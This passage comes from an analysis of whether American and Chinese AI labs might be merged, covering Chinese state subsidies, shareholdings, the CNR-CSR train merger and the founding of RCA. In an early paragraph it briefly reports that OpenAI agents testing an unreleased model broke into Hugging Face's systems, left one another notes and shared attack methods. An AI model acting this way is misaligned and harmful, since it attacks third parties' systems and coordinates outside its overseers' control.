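Some of these steps would make a merger easier. Common audits would give officials comparable information about each lab's safety and security. Public shareholdings would let the government take part in negotiations. Clayton's task force could become a single channel of command in an emergency, with contacts already in place at every company. The voluntary merger that Aschenbrenner predicted would need most of these things too.

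Washington's tighter control over separate labs makes a merger less necessary. The government wants early warning of dangerous AI abilities, models for its military, and some influence over who else can use them. By the end of 2026 it could get much of this from separate companies. It had several suppliers to choose from, and private investors were still paying for research. A merger would have put those advantages at risk and brought lawsuits while Chinese labs were close behind.

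However, controlling releases is different from controlling research. Officials reportedly asked the labs to submit models as close to launch as possible, when most of the training is finished. A review at that stage cannot pool the companies' compute or stop them racing to train the next model, and it leaves several sets of weights for spies to steal. These are the main problems that supporters want a single project to solve.

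Accidents during testing could lead the government to involve itself more deeply in the labs. Nolan describes how OpenAI agents working with an unreleased model broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had left one another notes and shared partial methods of attack. A pre-release review would have come too late. The task force's October instruction covers such incidents, but only after a lab has noticed and reported them. If a serious accident went unreported, officials would have a reason to demand a permanent presence inside the labs, which they could establish without merging the labs.

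## China's sponsorship of competing AI champions

China's government has also kept its AI developers separate, but it began sponsoring them long before the US government took a close interest in American developers. Since 2017, Chinese ministries, provinces and cities have given money, data, compute and official titles to many companies, including direct competitors.

### The 2017 plan

The policy dates from the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's best in AI by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030.

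The State Council's plan called for "a number of" world-leading AI companies rather than one. Under a principle it called "market-dominant", companies would choose their own technical approaches while the government planned, funded and regulated. But officials who wanted a single project could also quote the plan, because it appeals to the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", a phrase Chinese officials associate with state projects such as the country's atomic bomb.

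Its most centralised part was a national research project on basic AI theory and shared technology, which is still running, and even there applicants compete for funding. *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, the project office's first open call for proposals of 2026, offers two-year funding for six tasks. One is to build AI agents that form scientific hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. The office wants the results of the funded work to be more open and more widely used in China, and it encourages local governments and the market to play a full part.

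### A national team with assigned positions

In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek, according to DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019). The ministry added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018. By August 2019 the "national team" had 15 members, among them Huawei for basic software and hardware, JD.com for supply chains and Xiaomi for the home.

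Each member had to build an "open innovation platform", a set of tools, data and models that smaller companies could use. China's Ministry of Science and Technology set the rules in its *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019). Companies applied to run the platform for a field, and a panel of experts judged their technology and plans. In principle, each field would have only one platform. The company paid most of the cost, its province provided supportive policies, and the ministry could close a platform that failed in its duties or had "a negative effect on society".

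The ministry was therefore trying to divide the work rather than create competition. China's industry ministry left more room for competition in a separate 2018 scheme. It planned to support up to three companies in each of 17 areas, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to boost its ‘national team’*.

The members benefited mainly from access to public systems. Baidu got places to test its cars, Alibaba could connect its software to city infrastructure, and iFlytek worked with the Shanghai courts on a system for handling cases. Tencent got public medical data, and its software screened patients in Shenzhen for diabetic eye disease. But Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, found that contracts and regulations tightly control what AI companies may do with government data. Companies often use synthetic, public or their own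 data instead.

Most companies on the team had no state shareholders. Cheng and Lim searched annual reports and other disclosures and found no state shareholding in ten of the 15 companies in December 2024. The state's average holding across all 15 was 6.17 per cent, largely because of its stakes in Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras (41.6 per cent), and Yitu, a facial recognition company (23.72 per cent). Cheng and Lim's text and table differ on which companies have state owners, and Yitu appears only in the table, but in both versions most companies have none.

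The state can also influence these companies through shareholdings and political ties. A state investor may hold a "golden share", often about 1 per cent of a company, with special rights such as a veto over major investments or senior appointments. A fund controlled by China's internet regulator has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. The state-owned telephone company China Mobile held about 12 per cent of iFlytek by 2021 and could nominate a member of the board's strategy committee, though it had agreed not to buy more shares without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have held seats in national political bodies.

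Cheng and Lim think Beijing prefers this arrangement because state control would slow the companies down and make foreign governments suspicious. It has not always reassured foreign governments. The United States put SenseTime and Megvii on a trade blacklist in 2019, although Cheng and Lim found no state shareholding in either.

### How a goal in Beijing becomes a subsidy in Shenzhen

China's support for AI companies usually reaches them in four steps:

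1. Beijing sets goals. The cabinet addressed China’s State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) to every province and ministry. An official at the national planning agency then promised money from the central budget and from bonds that local governments issue, as China Daily (2025) reported.
2. Provinces and cities write their own plans and compete to host companies. Shanghai announced its version of the 2017 plan within four months, according to the policy database Global Trade Alert. In early 2025 the city of Beijing, Shenzhen and Guangdong province all announced plans for AI or robotics within ten days of one another, as Caixin Global (2025) records.
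3. Several contenders receive the money. Cities give companies vouchers towards the cost of compute, pay part of their research bills, and buy shares through government venture capital funds.
4. National bodies favour the winners late. A national AI fund with 60 billion yuan to invest opened in January 2025, but it did not invest in DeepSeek until June 2026, when the company was already worth about $59 billion.

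In December 2024, Shenzhen set aside 500 million yuan ($68.6 million) to help AI companies rent compute, 50 million for training data and 300 million a year for research, according to *Shenzhen showers AI companies, workers with cash to boost local industry* (Luo, 2024). No company could claim more than 10 million yuan for compute, so the city would have to support at least 50 companies to spend the full 500 million.

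The limit of ten million yuan, about $1.4 million, could pay for a start-up's experiments or for adapting an existing model, but not for training a frontier model. Shenzhen's entire compute budget would cover less than two days of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. A city that wanted to create a single champion would not have set that limit.

Companies can also choose between cities based on costs and subsidies. Hangzhou planned to give out 250 million yuan in compute subsidies, and AI News reports that Shanghai's high costs often push start-ups towards Hangzhou. A separate Hangzhou package offered up to 30 million yuan per project, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hangzhou dangles up to 30 million yuan in AI subsidies*.

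Shanghai responded in July 2025 with about 1 billion yuan (roughly $140 million) in subsidies. Yicai Global's *Shanghai to Offer USD1.4 Billion of AI Subsidies to Drive Adoption, Innovation* overstates the dollar figure tenfold in its headline. The city would pay up to 30 per cent of the cost of advanced research projects, capped at 50 million yuan each, and it launched a 3 billion yuan fund to invest in models, data and compute. By the end of 2025, developers in Shanghai alone had registered 137 large models with the authorities, according to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality.

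### Who owns the model developers

Private shareholders own most of the companies that build China's leading models. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and Tencent's in Hong Kong. Cheng and Lim found no state shareholding in Tencent or in Alibaba's cloud business, apart from the small stakes in subsidiaries.

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026. By mid-June, according to Jiang, Zhipu had a market value of $95 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion, while private investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion. DeepSeek, the best known abroad, was then worth less than Zhipu.

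Zhipu has had unusually broad support from local governments. It grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, but over about three weeks in March 2025 it raised money from state investors in three other cities. A round that included Hangzhou's city funds brought in more than 1 billion yuan, a state-owned group from Zhuhai invested 500 million, and Chengdu invested 300 million. Each city hoped to attract some of the company's business.

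In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and created TikTok. This stake, known as a golden share, came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance said in 2023 that international investors owned about 60 per cent of the parent company, and that its founders and employees owned the rest.

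DeepSeek's state investors hold small stakes, mostly without votes. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the partnership for the second round's investors holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 per cent of the round, which works out at roughly 1.3 per cent of the company. The national AI fund, which invested on separate terms in the first round, can vote and sell its shares at any time, whereas the other outside investors must wait five years to sell, according to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. People had expected another state fund, which normally invests in semiconductors, to lead that round rather than Liang Wenfeng.

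Many of these investors back more than one developer. China Mobile has invested in both iFlytek and DeepSeek. Tencent builds its own models and was one of the two largest contributors to DeepSeek's second funding round. Alibaba owned about 36 per cent of Moonshot in 2024 while developing Qwen. As in the United States, shared owners have not stopped the companies from competing.

### A champion the ministry had not chosen

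The ministry had chosen all 15 members of the national team by 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. Four of them worked on computer vision, under similar labels such as "visual computing" and "visual perception", and none had general-purpose language models as its field. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance were never on the team.

Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took no outside investment for three years. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders seemed surprised when the company's R1 model reached the frontier in early 2025. They then invited AI founders to high-level Communist Party meetings and encouraged local governments to use AI in critical infrastructure. The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) calls DeepSeek "China's national AI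 champion", but the company earned that description before it received any state money.

The ministry did better with Alibaba, one of its first four choices. Developers around the world now use Alibaba's Qwen models, although the ministry had picked the company to manage traffic and water supplies. Officials recognised a capable company but did not foresee what it would be good at, and perhaps no one could have expected more of them in 2017.

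DeepSeek is also weaker evidence against state support than it first appears. Its researchers came largely from state-funded Chinese universities. Its founder owns a hedge fund, which few founders do, and a start-up without a rich founder might have needed a city's subsidies to get as far.

### Did the state's money help?

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of government investment in Chinese AI companies. It combines two commercial databases of venture capital deals with China's company registration records. Because government funds often invest in other funds, the study traces investments through up to four layers of ownership, linking more than 90 per cent of them to particular companies.

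Researchers found 1,863 Chinese government funds, which had invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023. About 23 per cent of this, or some $210 billion, went to AI companies. This category is very broad, because the researchers identified AI companies from their registration records. They counted 1.4 million, most of which were not trying to build anything like a frontier model.

Beraja and colleagues measured a company's performance by the number of software products it had produced. Government funds chose companies that had fewer products than those chosen by private funds, but the government-backed companies then grew faster. Their software output had risen by about 500 per cent by 2023, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre. They still produced less in total than the privately backed companies.

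Growth rates can exaggerate the progress of companies that start small. A company that goes from one product to six has grown by 500 per cent, while one that goes from ten to 40 has grown by 300 per cent but added six times as many products. Product counts also don't measure quality. Beraja and colleagues accounted for differences that existed between companies before they received investment, but they present their results as descriptive. A fund may have helped a company grow, or it may have chosen one that was already about to grow.

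Government money also attracted private money. Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both, 71 per cent got government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested directly than when its money had come through another fund, and slightly more likely still when the fund came from the company's home region. They seem to have considered which companies officials chose, not just which had cash. Officials may have known that a company had good technology, in which case their choices would improve how China invests in AI. Or private investors may have wanted to own whatever the government was likely to favour, which could send more money to well-connected companies.

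Private funds invest mainly along the wealthy coast, while government funds also invest heavily in poorer inland provinces, partly because many must invest locally. This can help good companies that private investors would have overlooked, but it can also fund AI companies in places with few engineers or customers.

A well-known example of waste comes from chip-making. A district government in Wuhan backed Hongxin, a start-up that planned to invest 128 billion yuan in a factory, and had to take it over in 2020 before it had produced any chips. Nobody has shown how common such failures are among AI companies. SCCEI concludes that it is unclear whether the innovation was worth the cost. The data end in 2023, too early to cover the success of DeepSeek or Qwen. Chinese labs have since had other help, such as what they learned from American models.

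### A deliberate contest or local rivalry

Some observers think Beijing deliberately encourages competition among Chinese AI companies because officials cannot know which technology will succeed, so they let provinces and companies try many things and support whatever works. The 2017 plan is some evidence for this, since in it the State Council told local governments to run pilot projects that would produce "replicable, promotable experience" for the rest of the country. The industry ministry's scheme to support up to three companies in each area also built competition into the selection. DigiChina adds that common technical standards could keep any one company from dominating a market, which would give officials a reason to welcome several.

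Others see the competition as a by-product of local interests. Local governments set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and Beraja and colleagues attribute this partly to rivalry among officials who wanted their own funds. Investing locally brought officials economic growth in their area and, in some cases, a chance to enrich themselves. On this view, cities back rival companies because each city wants a company of its own, whether or not the country needs that many.

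Xi Jinping seemed concerned about duplication between provinces in July 2025, when he asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. That December, a district of Guangzhou opened an AI bureau to address problems including "fragmented management", according to Xinhua (2025). The bureau might reduce duplication between local offices, but it also gives another local government a reason to want its own AI companies.

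The history of the national team fits the second explanation better. The science ministry wanted one company in each field, but DigiChina observed that by 2019 many of the companies were already competing in one another's fields. Beijing tolerated this unplanned competition and later benefited from it.

Beijing has some control over the rivalry. After it tightened the rules, local governments created about 115 venture capital funds a year from 2019, less than half the earlier rate. China's economy was also slowing, so the rules may explain only part of the fall.

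If the central government has been running the competition among the labs, it could merge them by picking one and moving the others' chips and researchers to it. If local interests keep the competition going, a merger would take companies away from cities that have spent years and hundreds of millions of yuan attracting them. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, would welcome a merger into that company, but Beijing's city government would have reason to object because it would lose Zhipu and Moonshot.

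## China's moves toward consolidation

Beijing has overruled company and local interests to merge national champions before, in industries where the state owned the firms. In the best-known case, the government split its train manufacturer into two competing companies, CNR in 2000 and CSR in 2002. In September 2014, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) announced that the government might recombine them (Viard 2014, *Railroaded?*). SASAC holds the central government's shares in many large companies.

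### Two train makers become one

Toh reported in *CNR, CSR merger likely to rattle global competition* that the train makers CNR and CSR built roughly 90 per cent of the trains running in mainland China but had less than 10 per cent of the market abroad. When they bid for the same foreign contracts, they drove down each other's prices. In a 2013 tender in Argentina, CSR reportedly offered carriages for little more than half of CNR's price. The state magazine Beijing Review (2014) blamed "cutthroat competition" and expected a merger to give Chinese train makers more influence overseas. Neither company needed rescuing. The magazine quoted Li Jin, an expert on state enterprises, as saying that a strong state firm usually takes over a failing one, but that these two were about equally strong.

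The state controlled both rail manufacturers, so it could merge them largely on its own. The State Council and SASAC approved the merger, and the combined company, CRRC, listed its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 8 June 2015, according to Belt and Road Portal's *CRRC Corporation Limited*. In *Merger of two Chinese rail manufacturing companies*, Bütikofer (2016), a member of the European Parliament, put CRRC's turnover at more than $30 billion, over twice that of its nearest competitor.

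The merger ended the undercutting but left China's state railway with one main supplier instead of two. Siemens and Alstom cited competition from CRRC when they tried to combine their train businesses, but the European Commission blocked the deal in 2019.

The government likewise split its main shipbuilding company in 1999 and recombined the two halves in 2019. Rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, are a closer parallel to AI because many of the miners were small private firms. During the 2010s the government limited production quotas to six large groups, so an independent mine could produce legally only by joining one of them. The government thus consolidated private firms without first owning them. In 2021 it merged parts of three of the groups into a single company.

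### Why private labs are harder to combine

*Built and Owned* (2026) reports that SASAC owns 1.3 per cent of one leading AI lab, Moonshot AI, through investment funds. The study, by WireScreen, a company that traces ownership through Chinese corporate filings, covers five independent model developers, including the Shanghai start-up StepFun.

| Lab | Who controls it | Government holding | Shares |
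|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng (81.6% economic interest) | 0.28%, before the autumn funding round | Private |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin (51.8%) | 18.1%, all through funds | Private |
| StepFun | Founder-led; new share register pending | Shanghai state investors; size unknown | Private |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie (72.1% of votes at listing) | No figure given | Hong Kong |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together (30.2%) | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Hong Kong |

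Eighteen government bodies together own 18.1 per cent of Moonshot, among them the national pension fund, Shenzhen's finance bureau and the city government of Yangzhou. None appears on the company's list of shareholders. Even if all 18 wanted a merger and could vote their shares together, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, would outvote them.

A merger of MiniMax and Zhipu would also need the support of public shareholders, who would expect a good price. Tencent has invested in all five labs and Alibaba in three, which might help with negotiations, but both are also competitors.

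Developers must register generative AI services before offering them to the Chinese public, and officials could use this requirement to push labs to merge, much as they used mining quotas. Officials are also pressing labs to give up holding companies registered abroad. StepFun dismantled its foreign structure in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering the same before a Hong Kong listing. Moving ownership into China would make a later merger easier to arrange under Chinese law, although the labs' simpler reason for doing it is to sell shares.

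### The campaign against price wars

Chinese officials use the word "involution" for competition in which companies keep cutting prices and adding capacity until nobody makes money. In July 2025 a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping called for an end to disorderly price-cutting and the orderly closure of outdated factories. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* reports that a revised competition law followed on 15 October, which raised penalties and added offences covering abuses by online platforms, including below-cost pricing.

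Robotics was the closest the campaign came to the AI labs. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, responded to fears of a bubble in robots that use AI. It promised industry standards and "entry and exit mechanisms", as MLex's *China outlines plan to advance development of embodied-intelligence industry* (2025) reports. Exit rules can force weak companies to close or merge with stronger ones, but the NDRC did not propose combining the robot makers into one company.

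AI developers have some of the same problems. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million, or about 12 yuan for every yuan it earned, according to Caixin Global (2025). Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese customers pay little for text models, so labs increasingly look for revenue abroad. They compete with one another there too. At one point in July 2026, six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace popular with developers, came from six different Chinese companies, Fortune (2026) reported.

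Price competition among Chinese AI labs looks like the competition between the train makers CNR and CSR, but the argument for merging is weaker. A train contract goes to one bidder, and when both bidders are Chinese, a lower price only helps the foreign buyer. Cheap Chinese AI models, however, win customers who might otherwise have bought American ones. A merged Chinese lab could charge more, but it would lose some of those customers.

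High costs have also led some companies to drop out without an order from Beijing. Several of the start-ups that investors called "AI tigers" have stopped building their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. But other companies have taken their place, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan.

### A chip merger that failed

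China's most ambitious recent planned merger in AI hardware was between Hygon, which designs processors and AI chips, and Sugon, which builds servers. Sugon had nurtured Hygon as a start-up and still owned 27.96 per cent of it (zhangxinyue, 2025, *China's Chip Industry Gets Its Defining Deal*). Hygon would have acquired Sugon, its largest shareholder, and paid entirely in new shares. Together they could have sold complete systems in competition with Huawei.

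Hygon abandoned its merger with Sugon in December 2025. The deal valued Sugon at about 116 billion yuan ($16 billion) and would have increased the number of Hygon shares by 35 per cent. The stated reasons were changes in the market and the complexity of the merger (Caixin Global, 2025). Share swaps are vulnerable to market changes because the two sides agree an exchange rate in advance, and if prices move, the terms become worse for one of them. VeriSilicon, a Shanghai chip designer, dropped its purchase of Nuclei the same month. Caixin Global (2025) links both failures to a widening gap between what listed buyers would pay and what private owners wanted.

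The merger of Hygon and Sugon failed even though it fitted Beijing's goal of self-sufficiency in chips and Sugon's controlling shareholder belongs to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. But the companies had proposed the merger themselves, and one that the State Council had ordered might have survived a change in share prices. The AI labs would be harder to value than Hygon and Sugon because most of them lose money and their worth depends on models they have yet to build.

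### Directing chips and data centres

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) oversees China's computing infrastructure. Since 2022 it has steered new data centres towards eight national hubs, several of them in western regions with cheap electricity. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use only Chinese AI chips.

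The pressure has helped create customers for Chinese chips. Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on domestic hardware. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune that this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022, when the United States began restricting chip exports. DeepSeek has reportedly moved to Huawei's Ascend chips.

As in the United States, officials could create a single project without any exchange of shares by sending nearly all new chips to one lab. So far Beijing has instructed labs on whose chips to buy, but several labs are still buying them. Those instructions have probably slowed the labs down, since Nvidia's chips are generally faster and easier to program than Chinese ones. A government that expected the first country with AGI to win everything would be unlikely to accept that delay for the sake of self-sufficiency.

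### Control over people, shares and sales

Beijing has tightened its control over the labs without merging them. One tool, the golden share, came from the media industry, where it let the state keep its influence over companies that were raising money from foreign investors, according to the data company Sayari (2026). Officials extended it to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as those companies gained more data and more influence over what people read.

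DeepSeek's arrangement is milder. The national AI fund has a vote there, but with 0.28 per cent it could not outvote Liang on anything. It may still have influence, because managers of a Chinese company are likely to listen to a state investor whatever the size of its stake.

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (26 May 2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that people doing important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Beijing had long imposed such limits on academics, public employees and executives of state companies, but Fortune (2026) notes that extending them to private firms was new and that it was unclear exactly who was covered.

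Investment rules that took effect on 1 July added limits on sending technical staff abroad or training people there when the work involves technology that China bans from export. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes the two measures together. An American project would struggle to stop researchers from leaving for foreign labs. Beijing has already begun to restrict such departures, but it can't make researchers who stay work well for a lab they didn't choose.

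The strongest intervention came after Meta bought Manus, an AI agent start-up founded in China that had moved its headquarters to Singapore, for about $2 billion. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that in a one-line statement on 27 April 2026, the NDRC prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) called the order a surprise and expected it to have a chilling effect on the industry. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that Manus had raised $500 million from other investors by October.

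The Manus order shows that Beijing can undo a large AI deal quickly and with almost no explanation. Beijing acted under foreign investment rules, which would not let it force two Chinese labs to merge. The order also kept Manus independent, whereas the sale would have absorbed it into a larger lab.

### A law for many developers

China still had no national AI law on 3 November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one, along with separate legislation on data, compute and algorithms. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

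The standards would apply from a model's development to its use. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and supervised "sandboxes", one for each industry, in which to try new products.

Much of this was already official policy. The five-year plan of March 2026 called for a "full life-cycle risk management system" with safety monitoring and emergency response, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). In a report that month, the NDRC called for faster work on preventing AI risks, in slightly more specific terms than the year before, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Officials have not said when the law will be ready. Its announced parts,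 such as help with compliance costs, would suit a government that expected to keep regulating many companies.

### No merger of model developers so far

By early December 2026, no order or official proposal to merge China's leading model developers had become public. The year's AI takeovers were small. *谁会成为中国AI产业整合的第一批买方？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on consolidation in the industry, cites deals such as the software company Digiwin's purchase of 51 per cent of a smaller firm for 196 million yuan and Richinfo's outright purchase of another for 364 million. Both sums were far less than what DeepSeek raised that autumn.

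Some reports use the language of consolidation without describing a merger. In May, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported that a "national team" was consolidating around a select group of AI champions, but this team was made up of state investors buying into several labs. Moonshot's new shareholders included a Beijing city AI fund, a fund under a Shanghai state group, and China Mobile, which could also give Moonshot more reliable access to compute.

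The labs were preparing to list shares as separate companies. MiniMax and Zhipu were each working on a second listing in mainland China, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). StepFun was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong and DeepSeek in Shanghai. Regulators must approve mainland listings, and each one they approve would add shareholders whom Beijing would have to satisfy or override in a merger.

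Observers disagree about how much Beijing favours DeepSeek. Asia Society thinks DeepSeek's valuation depends partly on an expectation of long-term state support. The Wire China argues that Beijing is coordinating DeepSeek with the rest of the AI supply chain while nurturing many other companies, and calls it naive to see the state's investment as simple backing for a national champion. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the overall strategy "managed pluralism". The state's purchases in 2026 fit the view that Beijing is backing many companies better, because they included Moonshot and StepFun as well as DeepSeek.

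### What could change Beijing's mind

The best reason for a merger is that chips are scarce, which is also what leads to the fictional Chinese merger in *AI 2027*. If five labs each had a fifth of the country's training chips, a merged lab could attempt a training run five times as large as any of them could alone. It would also stop paying for five versions of the same basic model.

The gain would be smaller in practice. The labs' chips are in different places and come from different makers, and engineers cannot easily use Huawei and Nvidia chips together in one run. Chinese labs also publish many of their models and methods, so a discovery at DeepSeek can help Moonshot within weeks. Beijing could get much of the remaining benefit by building one very large data centre and lending it to the labs in turn.

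An American merger might do more than the chips to push China toward consolidation. Siemens and Alstom reacted to CRRC by trying to merge, and Chinese leaders could react to a single American project by merging their own labs, especially if they thought its purpose was to keep AGI from everyone else. Chinese developers also learn from publicly sold American models. If an American project kept its best models secret, each Chinese lab would have to discover more for itself, and pooling the labs' researchers would become more attractive. Beijing has not said how it would respond.

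Chinese leaders express fear of losing control of AI. At a conference in July 2026, Xi called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. This fear could be a reason to merge the labs, since one lab would be easier to inspect than seven. But a government acting mainly on this fear would probably restrict open models first, since it could not recall them once they were released. In November Wang instead said that China would continue to encourage open development.

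Concern about private funding holds Beijing back, as do the cities that want to keep their own labs. Private investors pay for most of the research, and they remember the state's 2021 crackdown on technology companies. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan that year for anticompetitive behaviour, extended the campaign to Tencent and Meituan, and pulled the ride-hailing company DiDi from app stores soon after it sold shares in New York. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes how the crackdown worsened an existing shortage of private funding. A forced merger could also reduce private funding for the labs, which are now raising record sums.

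A merger would also put foreign sales at risk. Zhipu was already on an American trade blacklist when it listed in Hong Kong, and in June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. Customers abroad can still choose a lab that is on neither list. If Beijing merged the labs, Washington could cover them all by blacklisting one company, and could readily justify doing so by citing the state's open control of it.

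A merger could weaken Beijing's leverage over its AI labs. Officials can now play DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot against one another, and if one lab's founder resists an instruction, the others still have reason to comply. With a single lab, the government would depend on whoever ran it. It could replace a private founder with an official, as it can at CRRC, but no official has yet built a frontier model.

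## Earlier mergers arranged by governments: RCA, ICL and Hynix

The Chinese government already owned both train makers that it combined into CRRC. Merging AI labs would mostly mean combining private companies, and other governments have done that. The United States helped create a single radio company, RCA, in 1919. Britain brought its computer makers together as ICL in 1968, and in 1999 South Korea pushed two memory chip makers to merge into the company now called SK Hynix.

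### RCA: removing a foreign owner

In early 1919 the most powerful radio transmitter in the world was General Electric's Alexanderson alternator, which could send signals reliably across the Atlantic. The British company Marconi wanted exclusive use of it and had offered about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters. Marconi already controlled American Marconi, the main commercial radio company in the United States. Britain also dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and the US Navy feared that the sale would give it control of world radio as well.

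*History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963), an official naval history, describes how two officers stopped it. Admiral Bullard and Commander Hooper met General Electric's directors in New York on 7 and 8 April and appealed to their patriotism. Bullard also privately told one of them, Owen Young, that President Wilson wanted an American radio company. The evidence for Wilson's role is weaker than for the Navy's, because the accounts of it date from 1929 or later, after both Wilson and Bullard had died.

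The directors dropped the sale, which left General Electric without a buyer for the alternator, on which it had spent more than $1 million. The Navy officers and Young agreed that the company should create a buyer by setting up its own international radio service. Young wanted a government charter that would make the service a monopoly, and the Navy helped to draft it with encouragement from the acting secretary, Franklin Roosevelt. But the secretary, Josephus Daniels, preferred government ownership and would not sign without consulting the cabinet and Congress. General Electric went ahead without the charter.

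It still needed American Marconi's stations and patents. After two months of talks, the British parent sold General Electric its 364,826 shares in American Marconi on 5 September 1919. The parent's directors were reluctant, but they believed Congress might soon outlaw foreign control of American radio stations. General Electric incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) that October, and RCA took over American Marconi's business in November. Under RCA's articles, every director and officer had to be a US citizen, and foreigners could vote no more than 20 per cent of the stock. Bullard sat in on board meetings as the government's representative. American Marconi's employees kept their jobs and noticed little change apart from the new name on their pay cheques.

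RCA could not yet build a complete radio system because General Electric, the telephone company AT&T and the manufacturer Westinghouse each held patents that the others needed. Without an agreement between them, nobody could legally make the three-element vacuum tube, which amplified radio signals. In January 1920 the Navy wrote to General Electric and AT&T, urging them to reach one. AT&T agreed to share its patents that July and bought $2.5 million of RCA shares, and Westinghouse joined the arrangement a year later. General Electric would make 60 per cent of the equipment and Westinghouse 40 per cent, and RCA would sell it.

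The patent pool ended a deadlock. AI labs face no close equivalent, since several can already build a frontier model on their own. But the pool also gave RCA great power over its competitors. By December 1920 Hooper was complaining that RCA refused to sell tubes to rival radio operators, or to shipowners who didn't lease its equipment or use its maintenance service. A year later Hooper, who had campaigned for a monopoly, warned a senator that monopoly held back the technology and kept prices high.

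The Navy tried to keep one of RCA's competitors, the Federal Telegraph Company, in business. It gave back the patents it had bought from Federal during the war so that Federal could build radio stations in China. But Federal ran short of money, and in September 1922 it put the project into a joint company in which RCA owned 70 per cent.

As broadcasting grew, Americans bought 100,000 radio receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923, far more than RCA and its partners could supply. Other manufacturers filled the gap, and RCA sued them for infringing its patents. Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, and Time's *A Radio Monopoly?* reported that the commission found RCA had a "virtual monopoly". According to the magazine Radio Broadcast, RCA controlled about 2,000 patents.

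RCA began licensing reputable manufacturers on fairer terms in 1927, and the commission dismissed its complaint against the company the next year. The Justice Department brought its own antitrust case in 1930. To settle it, General Electric and Westinghouse agreed in 1932 to give up their shares in RCA, which remained a single company.

The merger worked by the Navy's original standard. Ten years later, Americans controlled their country's international radio, and RCA also owned NBC, the first national broadcasting network. RCA's *A Quarter-Century of Radio Progress* (1944) lists more than 50 direct circuits to foreign countries. Thirty years after the merger, RCA was a leading maker of television sets. But nobody had planned RCA for broadcasting, and it handled the first rush of demand badly.

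### ICL: a British answer to IBM

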